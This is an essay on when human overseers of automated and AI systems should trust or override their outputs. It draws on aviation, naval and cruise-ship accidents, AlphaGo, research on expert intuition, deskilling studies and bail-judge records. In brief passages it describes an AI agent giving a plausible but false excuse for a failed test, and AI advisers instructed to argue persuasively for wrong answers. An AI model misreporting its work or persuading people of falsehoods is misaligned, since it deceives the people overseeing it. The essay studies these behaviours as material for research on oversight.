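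The warning's behaviour made the truth even harder to believe. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. It therefore went quiet when the stall was severe and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, the correct response. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by raising the nose again. To someone who did not know about the 60-knot limit, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the problem.

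Klein and colleagues center their account on the pilot's belief that the aircraft could not stall, which the investigators treat as only one possibility. They also suggest that the more experienced pilot took over and put the nose down, while the official report attributes those inputs to the pilot who had been flying all along. Their version is easier to follow than the official one, and is a small example of how a plausible story can differ from the record.

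A direct reading of the angle between the wings and the air would have shown whether the plane was stalling or flying too fast, but the cockpit did not display one. The crew did have indirect evidence. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the nose was up, the engines were near full power, and the plane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. That combination fits a stall but not excessive speed. But the crew would have had to combine those readings while several alarms were sounding.

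These pilots judged the warning much as other crews had. The BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings and found that almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Turbulence can set off very short warnings at high altitude, and the investigators accept that these don't require urgent action if the flight is otherwise steady. That would have been a fair reason to doubt the first brief warnings on flight 447, but a much weaker reason to doubt one that lasted 54 seconds.

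An output can also look wrong because the system is better at the task than the people judging it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, and expert commentators at first took the move for a mistake. AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, estimated that a human would choose the move about one time in 10,000. It played the move because its search through possible continuations rated it highly, and AlphaGo went on to win the game.

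The proper way to judge move 37 was to compare how the game was likely to go after it with how it would go after the move the experts preferred, not to look at who won, since a good player can win despite a bad move. AlphaGo's search had made roughly that comparison, looking at far more positions than a commentator could. An expert with the power to override the program would probably have replaced a strong move with a weaker one.

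In the fourth game, however, AlphaGo responded badly to an unexpected move by Lee, then made several odd moves that really were poor, and Lee won. Spectators who had concluded from the second game that AlphaGo's strangest moves were its best would have misjudged these moves.

### False stories that made sense

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. About an hour later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without allowing for wind and current. Nobody had programmed the autopilot to recognise the change. Over the next 34 hours the ship drifted about 17 miles off course, while the map on the bridge showed it on track. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) reconstructs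 the voyage.

On the second evening the chief officer expected a buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. A radar target appeared at about the expected time, distance and bearing, and he took it for the buoy. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes, but glare from the setting sun stopped him from seeing it. He told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, without mentioning that he had identified it only by radar.

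The second officer, who took over the watch, never found the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". In terms of the plausibility transition model, he closed a gap with an assumption. His lookouts also reported a yellow light, several high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged each report but took no action. At 22:25 the ship ran aground near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

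Each anomaly should have made the officers more doubtful that the ship was on course. The NTSB suggests that the map was so vivid and convincing that it outweighed the anomalies. The officers also had good reason to trust the GPS, which had been reliable for more than three years. The error was much easier to see from outside the ship. The crew of a fishing boat, who could see the ship itself and had no map showing it somewhere else, tried to radio it because large cruise ships did not normally go there.

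The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour to check it, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots were bound to match the map. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position differed too much from the autopilot's own estimate. But once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both used the same speed and heading data and produced the same wrong position. Neither check could reveal the error, because comparing two sources helps only if one can be right when the other is wrong.

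The ship had an independent radio navigation system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position when the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems twice that afternoon and found them about a mile apart, but the investigators concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking them. The depth alarm would have been another independent check, but it was set to zero instead of the usual three metres. At the usual setting, it might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

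On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* misread correct data from their computer, whereas the officers of the *Royal Majesty* correctly read a display that was wrong. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civilian and military traffic. The crew expected an attack and concluded that the aircraft was a fighter descending towards them. It was Iran Air flight 655, and the ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board.

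Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, he found that the airliner had been climbing in a civilian air corridor and that the *Vincennes*' crew had misinterpreted the ship's data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing. Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* adds that the ship's data tapes recorded a steady climb and a continuous identification signal, and that data from another American ship, the USS *Sides*, matched the tapes.

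Klein and colleagues describe the captain as comparing two stories, one about an airliner and one about an attack. Neither fitted everything he had heard, but he rejected the airliner story because its conflicts were harder to explain away. That was reasonable given the reports he was receiving, since an airliner would not normally dive towards a warship. But his plausibility check compared those reports with what he knew about aircraft, so it could not reveal that they misstated what the computer had recorded. Someone could have settled whether the aircraft was climbing or diving by reading its altitude from the system twice, a few seconds apart.

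The mistaken account persisted after the attack. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been flying at more than 500 miles an hour, diving, and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his statement with Fogarty's finding that the plane was flying at 400 to 475 miles an hour, climbing, and inside the corridor.

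Woods and colleagues start from the premise that the same factors govern expertise and error. Petrov and the captain of the *Vincennes*, for example, both asked whether the information in front of them looked like a real attack, and both chose the story that required less explaining away. Petrov was right partly because he had an accurate report of what the satellites showed and a sound idea of what an attack would look like. The captain had been given a false report, and his way of comparing the stories could not make up for that.

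### How much strangeness reveals

Strangeness is evidence of error only to the extent that wrong outputs look strange more often than right ones (a likelihood ratio above 1). The table uses invented figures for three systems that each get 5% of their outputs wrong.

| | Wrong outputs that look strange | Right outputs that look strange | Chance of error if an output looks strange | Chance of error if it looks normal |
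|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude system | 80% | 5% | 46% | 1.1% |
| Fluent system | 15% | 5% | 14% | 4.5% |
| Fluent system that outperforms its overseer | 15% | 15% | 5% | 5% |

With the crude system, an overseer who investigates only the strange outputs will catch four in five errors, and nearly half of the outputs they investigate will be wrong. With the fluent system, they will miss most errors, because most errors look normal. If the system also does good work that the overseer can't follow, strange outputs are no more likely to be wrong than normal ones. All three systems are equally accurate, so an overseer could not tell from the error rate alone how far to trust their sense that something looks wrong.

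The link can therefore weaken because wrong outputs look more normal, as the false position did on the *Royal Majesty*, or because right outputs look stranger, as AlphaGo's did. The likelihood ratio could even fall below 1 if a system gave conventional answers when it failed to solve a problem and unconventional ones when it succeeded. A strange output would then be more likely to be right than a normal one, and an overseer who blocked strange outputs would block some of the system's best work.

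It helps to ask whether an output looks strange because it is unfamiliar or because it contradicts an observation. Move 37 was unfamiliar and went against the habits of good players, but it did not conflict with any established fact. Unfamiliarity may show only that the overseer's experience is limited. The red lights that the lookouts saw did conflict with the map, because they came from radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, and ships in the lanes could not normally see them. When an output contradicts an observation, at least one of them has to be wrong, and the overseer can try to find out which.

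### Why fluent errors are hard to spot

Language models weaken the link between plausibility and correctness mainly by making wrong outputs look normal. When older software failed, it often produced an error code or an impossible number. A language model learns to continue text as people would, so its false answers usually have the same grammar, tone and layout as its true ones. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that convince the rater, even wrong ones.

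Research that predates language models suggests that wording alone can affect plausibility. Klein and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Louise Connell and Mark Keane, in which a short scenario's believability depended partly on whether its events fitted what readers already knew and partly on whether its words tend to appear in similar contexts. Language models learn those patterns of word use, so a model's account of why a patient is safe to discharge, or why a program crashed, may gain some plausibility from its wording before the reader has considered whether the stated causes would produce the effect.

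A language model can also supply a fluent explanation along with its output, whereas the second officer on the *Royal Majesty* had to think of his own excuse for the missing buoy. Suppose an AI agent reports that one test failed "because of a temporary network problem". An unexplained failure would have made the overseer curious, but this cause is easy to imagine, so the overseer has little reason to look further.

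People's objections to such systems can be weak evidence that the advice is wrong. In the 2026 used-car study by Mishra and colleagues, participants overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so the likelihood ratio of an objection was only about 1.4. An objection raised the chance that the advice was wrong from 25% to 32%, and acceptance lowered it to 22%.

The participants who saw written explanations along with the verdict accepted more of the advice, both good and bad. Their objections were only slightly more informative, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for those who saw only the verdict.

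Seeing an AI's answer first can make its errors even harder to catch. This seems to have happened to the raters in Shi and colleagues' study of AI safety questions, perhaps because they never formed their own expectations to compare with the AI's answers.

Neither study compared fluent errors with clumsy ones, so they cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from fluency. A bare verdict on a car's price is not very fluent, and some of the safety questions would have been hard however the model had worded its answers. The participants also mostly judged matters they had no special knowledge of. An expert may notice a wrong dose or an impossible date as easily in a well-written paragraph as in a badly written one.

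A well-written but wrong output is least likely to persuade an overseer who knows a fact that contradicts it. A nurse who knows that an old man's wife has died will reject a discharge plan that relies on her to care for him, however well it describes that care. Without that knowledge, the nurse would be in much the same position as the chief officer who saw a radar target where he expected a buoy.

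## When an overseer's intuition can be trusted

Sometimes an overseer feels sure that an output is wrong but knows no fact that contradicts it. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how often such intuitions mislead people, while Gary Klein studied experts whose intuitions proved right. They spent several years examining their differences and found that they agreed on most of the important issues (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

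Kahneman and Klein started from very different experiences. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Klein's formative experience was with fire commanders who made good decisions in under a minute.

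### Valid cues and a chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored knowledge to mind, and that knowledge supplies the answer. An experienced nurse can see that a baby is ill much as anyone can see that a friend is tired.

People can recognise only what they have had a chance to learn. Intuition therefore becomes skilled only in an environment with high validity, meaning one with cues that reliably indicate what is true or what will happen, and only after long practice with quick, clear feedback.

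Kahneman and Klein trust a fire commander's hunch that a floor will collapse more than a trader's hunch that a share will rise. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, but if public information reliably showed that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Kahneman and Klein also put less trust in experts' long-term political forecasts, because Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study found that these were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

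Validity does not mean certainty. A skilled poker player loses many hands but still makes better bets than a beginner.

This account can become circular. Kahneman and Klein infer from the failure of Tetlock's experts that the environment was unpredictable, but experts can also fail where good cues exist. Their own example is baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn but gave too much weight to how players looked. It is safer to look for separate evidence that the cues work, such as a statistical model that predicts well from them.

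### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Feedback can also be misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments that teach people wrong intuitions "wicked". He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling each patient's tongue, and he did not wash his hands in between. This spread the disease and made his predictions come true, so more experience would only have made him more confident.

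An overseer can fall into a milder version of this trap. Suppose a programmer distrusts code written in an unfamiliar style and always sends it back to the AI agent that wrote it. The agent rewrites the code, the new version works, and the programmer feels vindicated, even though nobody ran the first version and it might have worked too.

The programmer can easily check their intuitions by running some of the code they rejected. A nurse can't discharge patients just to see what happens, so their intuitions about discharge may stay untested for an entire career.

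### Expertise that covers only part of a job

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots did well, while stockbrokers, court judges and college admissions officers did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and poorly at others. For example, an auditor may be good at checking how much customers owe a company and much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

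Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule in most professions. Klein is mainly interested in experts who meet an unfamiliar case while doing their usual work, and he thinks good ones often notice that it is unfamiliar. Kahneman worries more about people who use what they know for a new purpose. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may wrongly assume that they are also good at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

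An expert who oversees an AI system can easily be using their intuition for a new purpose. A doctor who has diagnosed patients for twenty years has had a lot of feedback on their own diagnoses, but perhaps none on their judgments about when a particular model is wrong.

### Why feeling sure proves little

A ball and a bat cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at leading American universities give the wrong answer, and about 90% do at some less selective ones. The wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a right one would, so people can't tell that it's wrong by how it feels.

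According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Several weak pieces of evidence that repeat each other can therefore make a person very sure. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had this kind of evidence, because the positions they plotted by hand and their map both relied on the same faulty GPS.

Experts who are good at noticing that something is unusual may not be good at telling which of their own hunches are sound. Confidence is still somewhat informative. The clinicians who looked for sepsis in recordings of premature babies were right more often when they felt very sure. Kahneman and Klein also think that weather forecasters and engineers know their limits fairly well, because they use standard methods and get clear feedback. An overseer's confidence is therefore most informative where their intuition is likely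 to be good anyway. Kahneman and Klein advise judging a hunch by looking at the environment and at the person's opportunities to learn it.

### Where algorithms clearly do better

The reviews that compared clinicians with formulas mostly covered tasks with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people when validity is very low, because statistical analysis can identify weak cues and a formula applies them consistently. Predicting which few borrowers will default on a loan is one such task.

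In 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula contained only the clinician's own habits, so its advantage must have come from applying them consistently.

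Algorithms also do clearly better than people when validity is very high. People can perform such tasks almost perfectly, but their attention occasionally lapses. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic transport systems in airports.

In 2009, when most of the comparisons involved simple formulas, it was reasonable to conclude from this that an experienced person should do at least as well as an algorithm across a wide middle range. Modern systems, however, can learn complicated patterns from far more cases than any person will see. An intuition that meets both conditions is skilled by human standards, but it isn't necessarily better than the system's judgment. Go has valid cues and gives players quick, clear feedback, yet experts with years of practice mistook AlphaGo's move 37 for an error.

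Kahneman and Klein still insist that people supervise any algorithm that replaces human judgment. An algorithm needs the right variables, a measurable outcome and a body of similar past cases, and it can become obsolete when conditions change, so someone has to keep checking both its performance and its environment. They add that this supervision is hard to sustain because people become more passive once an algorithm is used to make the decisions.

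These reasons support watching the system's record more than overriding single outputs on a hunch. A hospital could compare the software's forecasts with readmissions each month, which doesn't require a nurse to have a strong feeling about any one patient. It might find that the forecasts have become less accurate since it began admitting sicker patients.

### Knowing the field and knowing the system

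A radiologist who oversees an AI tool needs to know what bleeding in the brain looks like, and it helps to know which scans the tool tends to misread. In the rule for a single override, medical knowledge makes the radiologist's alarm more informative, while knowing the tool improves the estimate of how likely an error was before the alarm.

Suppose the tool is wrong on 1% of scans overall but on 10% of those from one old scanner, and the radiologist flags 60% of wrong readings and 5% of right ones. A flagged reading then has about an 11% chance of being wrong overall, but a 57% chance if it came from the old scanner. If overriding a right reading is as harmful as accepting a wrong one, the radiologist should override only the flagged readings from the old scanner. A radiologist who doesn't know about the scanner can't make that distinction, however good they are at reading scans.

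Overseers get little practice at spotting errors when a system rarely makes them. Someone who reviews 20 outputs a day from a system that is wrong 1% of the time will see about 12 errors in 60 working days. If the overseer notices 60% of them and never hears about the rest, they have about seven to learn from, and those may be of several different kinds. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters need 10,000 hours of practice, though they point out that a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less.

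### Whether a model's errors have recognisable signs

Overseers can learn where a model fails only if its errors follow a pattern. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for such patterns across 4,900 school mathematics problems, which an existing dataset had sorted by the skill they required. They counted a skill as a weak area worth warning people about if the model got at least a third of the problems requiring it wrong. GPT-3.5 had five weak areas, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had only one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

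A person who learned GPT-4o's weak area perfectly would therefore have no warning of almost nine in ten of its errors. Rejecting every answer in that area could also discard up to two right answers for each wrong one. Other ways of sorting the problems might reveal more patterns, but these figures suggest that as a model improves, its remaining errors may become harder to predict from the type of question.

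Stringham and colleagues also tested whether people can be taught when to rely on an AI. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would rely on an AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail.

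The effect of the lessons varied by subject. On questions about global facts, people's accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. On moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not really fit. The study was small and had no untaught group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice.

An earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues found that similar teaching did not make people's final answers to such questions more accurate. Both results can be true, because someone may correctly suspect that the model's answer is wrong and still not know the right one. Such a suspicion is more useful to an overseer who can send the case to someone else than to one who must replace the output themselves.

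### Whether overseers find out who was right

Feedback seems to matter even more than the pattern of errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people hard questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most of the experiments was an AI model told to argue for a chosen answer. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

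When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they later trusted the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. After four conversations, these people followed an assistant that had always made false arguments for wrong answers at least as readily as one that had always been right.

Feedback only partly solved the problem. In the first experiment, the last conversation was about a question on which the person felt especially unsure. Even when the assistant had just been wrong four times in a row and everyone had seen the correct answers, it still persuaded 61% of people. They rated it as often wrong, but could not tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

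The participants in that experiment were psychology students whose initial answers were right only about half the time, so they had little knowledge to help them resist a persuasive argument. A specialist might do better. But an assistant that is always right or always wrong is much easier to learn about than one that errs once in a hundred outputs, so an overseer of a real system would need feedback on far more than four cases.

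Explanations help people learn about a system only if the explanations are accurate. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI's decisions from explanations of them and got feedback on each of 20 practice trials. With fully correct explanations, participants beat chance by the seventh trial. The group whose explanations were only 85% correct never clearly beat chance during practice. More practice might have helped, and predicting a decision is not the same as predicting an error. Still, an agent's own account of its reasoning may be wrong too often to help an overseer learn about the agent.

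There is less evidence on whether people can work out a failure pattern for themselves from ordinary use. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) found that people would pay less to use an AI tool after seeing it make more errors. They respond to the number of errors, but the paper leaves to future research how much their response depends on whether the pattern is easy to learn.

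### When the model changes

What an overseer learns about one model may be wrong for the next. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had different numbers of weak areas on the same mathematics problems. Jones and colleagues ran their first experiment with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by the time the paper appeared. An overseer whose system changes every three months might see only a dozen errors from each version before having to start learning again.

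Outdated knowledge can also do harm. Suppose an update cuts the tool's error rate on scans from the old scanner to 1%. When the radiologist feels alarmed by the tool's answer on one of these scans, the chance that the tool is wrong is now 11%, down from 57%. A radiologist who has not heard about the update will keep overriding the tool, and about eight in nine of those overrides will be harmful.

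People may be slow to notice differences between AI systems. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025) describes a beginner in data science who expected the AI in one program to be able to see a data file because another AI tool could. The beginner changed that expectation only after more than five failures. This is one person's experience, and the program produced an error message every time, whereas a new model that is wrong in a new way may not produce one.

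After an update, overseers' knowledge of the field remains much more reliable than their sense of where the system is weak. A dose that would have killed a patient last year would still kill one this year, whichever model recommends it. Overseers should therefore keep trusting objections based on medicine or engineering, but treat their sense of the system's weaknesses as untested until they have seen results from the updated system.

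### How overseers lose skill

Knowledge of the field can also fade if the system does most of the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem, argues that automating an industrial process leaves its human operators with two jobs: watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills get worse without use, so an expert who has only been watching may have become a beginner again by the time the machine fails. Emergencies also require more skill than normal operation.

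Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand. Later operators would lack that experience, and classroom teaching would not replace it.

Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because its decisions are better than a person's, and then asks a person to check whether those decisions are acceptable, it has given that person an "impossible task". The person can judge the decisions only in a general way. *Ironies of Automation* is a short argument that draws on other people's research, and it does not measure how quickly skills fade.

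In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the loss of skill in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. They studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. From then on, examinations were done with or without the tool depending on the date. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those without AI in the three months after.

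The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

Other changes might explain it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The later patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done before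 the AI was introduced. They may have come to depend on the tool, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Later results have been more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

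| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors found more while using it, but they showed no lasting gain once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the trial does not rule out a modest fall, to about 23%.

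Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from the Polish ones because they tested doctors after the AI was removed, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If so, the Polish doctors may have let their attention slip for a while without losing any skill. It may also matter that the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with the AI than without it, since removing a tool has little effect on people who never relied on it.

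Another study makes the first explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half of one centre's examination rooms for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the team included developers of the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

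The Polish result is therefore a warning, but later studies have not confirmed it. None of the three studies tested Bainbridge's worry about people who never learned to work without the machine. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

A small loss of skill can matter when the case for overriding is already close. The overseer who flags 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones was only just justified in overriding a system with a 1% error rate when a missed error was ten times as bad as a harmful override. If that overseer caught a fifth fewer errors, roughly the relative drop in the Polish study, the odds that a flagged output was wrong would fall from about 0.12 to just under the break-even point of 0.1, and accepting the output would become the better choice.

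Bainbridge recommended that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. An overseer of an AI system could work through some cases before seeing the system's answers. Bainbridge also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

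## What records of real overrides show

Courts, child-protection agencies and companies hold records of thousands of overrides by people doing their ordinary jobs. These records often show the outcome of only one of the two choices, so it is hard to tell whether the overrides helped. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether that person would have missed a court date or caused other trouble.

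Looking only at the people who were released does not solve this. Suppose a judge is good at spotting the few dangerous people among defendants with low risk scores, and jails them. The other low-scoring defendants then behave well after release, so the judge's good overrides make the algorithm's low scores look more accurate than they were.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large American city. Their main results match those of the 2023 working paper, which describes 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores from 1 to 6 and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

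A judge can depart from the algorithm by being stricter or more lenient overall, or by disagreeing about which defendants are risky. Only the second tests the judge's accuracy, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm's picks are the 80 defendants it scored lowest for risk. The judge has done better if fewer of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested again.

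The judge will have jailed some of the 80 people the algorithm would release, so the records don't show how those people would have behaved outside jail. Assuming the best or the worst about everyone in jail gives a range of 0% to 98% for the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm.

To narrow this down, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's practice of assigning cases more or less at random among judges working at similar times, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose score was below a certain level, so their records show how that whole group behaves, including the people a stricter judge would have jailed.

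Where no judge released everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, and extended the trend line to a 100% release rate. For all defendants together, the line gave a misconduct rate of 14.7%. They repeated this for the defendants below each score to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

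The result depends on extending the line correctly. As a check, the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made best-case and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### Nine judges in ten did worse

In the main analysis, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's would have been at the same release rate. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

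The averages support that last figure, although it sounds implausible. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released later missed court or were arrested again. If releasing everyone would have given a rate of 14.7%, the jailed defendants would have had a rate of only about 9% if released. The 9% is rough because a one-point error in the 14.7% would change it by about six points, but it gives no sign that the judges were jailing the riskiest people.

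The 10% estimate also has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could be close to zero or above 20%. The evidence that judges differ from one another is better. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For every percentage point by which a judge's earlier record predicted a worse result than the algorithm's, the later result was about 0.7 points worse on average.

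The law in this city did not allow judges to pursue any goal other than preventing misconduct, but they may have done so anyway. The results were similar, though, when the researchers counted only violent offences and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. Concern for racial fairness does not explain the weak results either, because judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer than it was.

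Ninety percent of the judges did worse than a simple points system, and 95% did worse than a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

### What set the better judges apart

The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to rank them, so Angelova and colleagues split them into a weaker group, who each had at least a 90% chance of being worse than the algorithm, and a better group of everyone else. On average, the weaker group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the better group's was 1.5 percentage points below it.

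The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as previous arrests. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but this estimate is imprecise.

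The groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model that imitated them, so the additional information they considered must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their model, much as Goldberg's clinicians had done worse than the formulas that imitated them.

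The records show some of what misled the weaker judges. They were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants also fell by about 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

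When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones put more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones put more on mental health, drug use and how much money the defendant had.

Better prediction may not fully explain the better judges' results. They more often ordered supervision or treatment for drugs or alcohol, while the weaker judges more often set cash bail. If treatment keeps people out of trouble, it accounts for some of the better judges' advantage, and they may not have been much better at choosing whom to release. Such overrides are still useful because they replace a choice between "release" and "detain" with a better plan.

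These judges also had little chance to learn a decisive fact. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. Someone who has looked after a patient for a week would not necessarily do as badly.

Records of overrides can also reflect pressures unrelated to accuracy. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to handle tensions within their institutions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which only some decisions came with an algorithmic recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges could expect less blame for being lenient. Judges may therefore follow a recommendation they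 disagree with, or override one mainly to avoid blame.

### When the score on the screen was wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault created something close to a test with planted errors. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. For a time, the software wrongly retrieved zeros for some of the family's records, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

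The staff followed the tool less often when its score was wrong. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where the score was too low, and in about 30% of the others. Their concern seems to have been justified. When investigators visited, the county then provided services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

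Calls that should have had the highest scores were investigated about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The staff had the caller's account of what was happening and could look up the family's history, which was still correct in the county's records. The faulty score missed both. Many of the staff had learned to read those records before the tool existed. In effect, the staff could redo part of the tool's work from the original data.

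The staff may not have recognised the errors, since someone who formed an opinion from the call and the records, and gave the score only a little weight, would have produced the same pattern. They apparently corrected many individual scores without realising the software had a fault. An organisation that relies on its overseers to find such a fault may wait a long time, even if they handle most cases well.

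The fault also was not random, and nobody could reproduce it afterwards. Families the fault scored too low were at higher risk than other families with the same correct score, so their calls may have sounded unusually alarming. The county learned much less about families it did not visit, so the study cannot show how many dangerous cases the staff dismissed.

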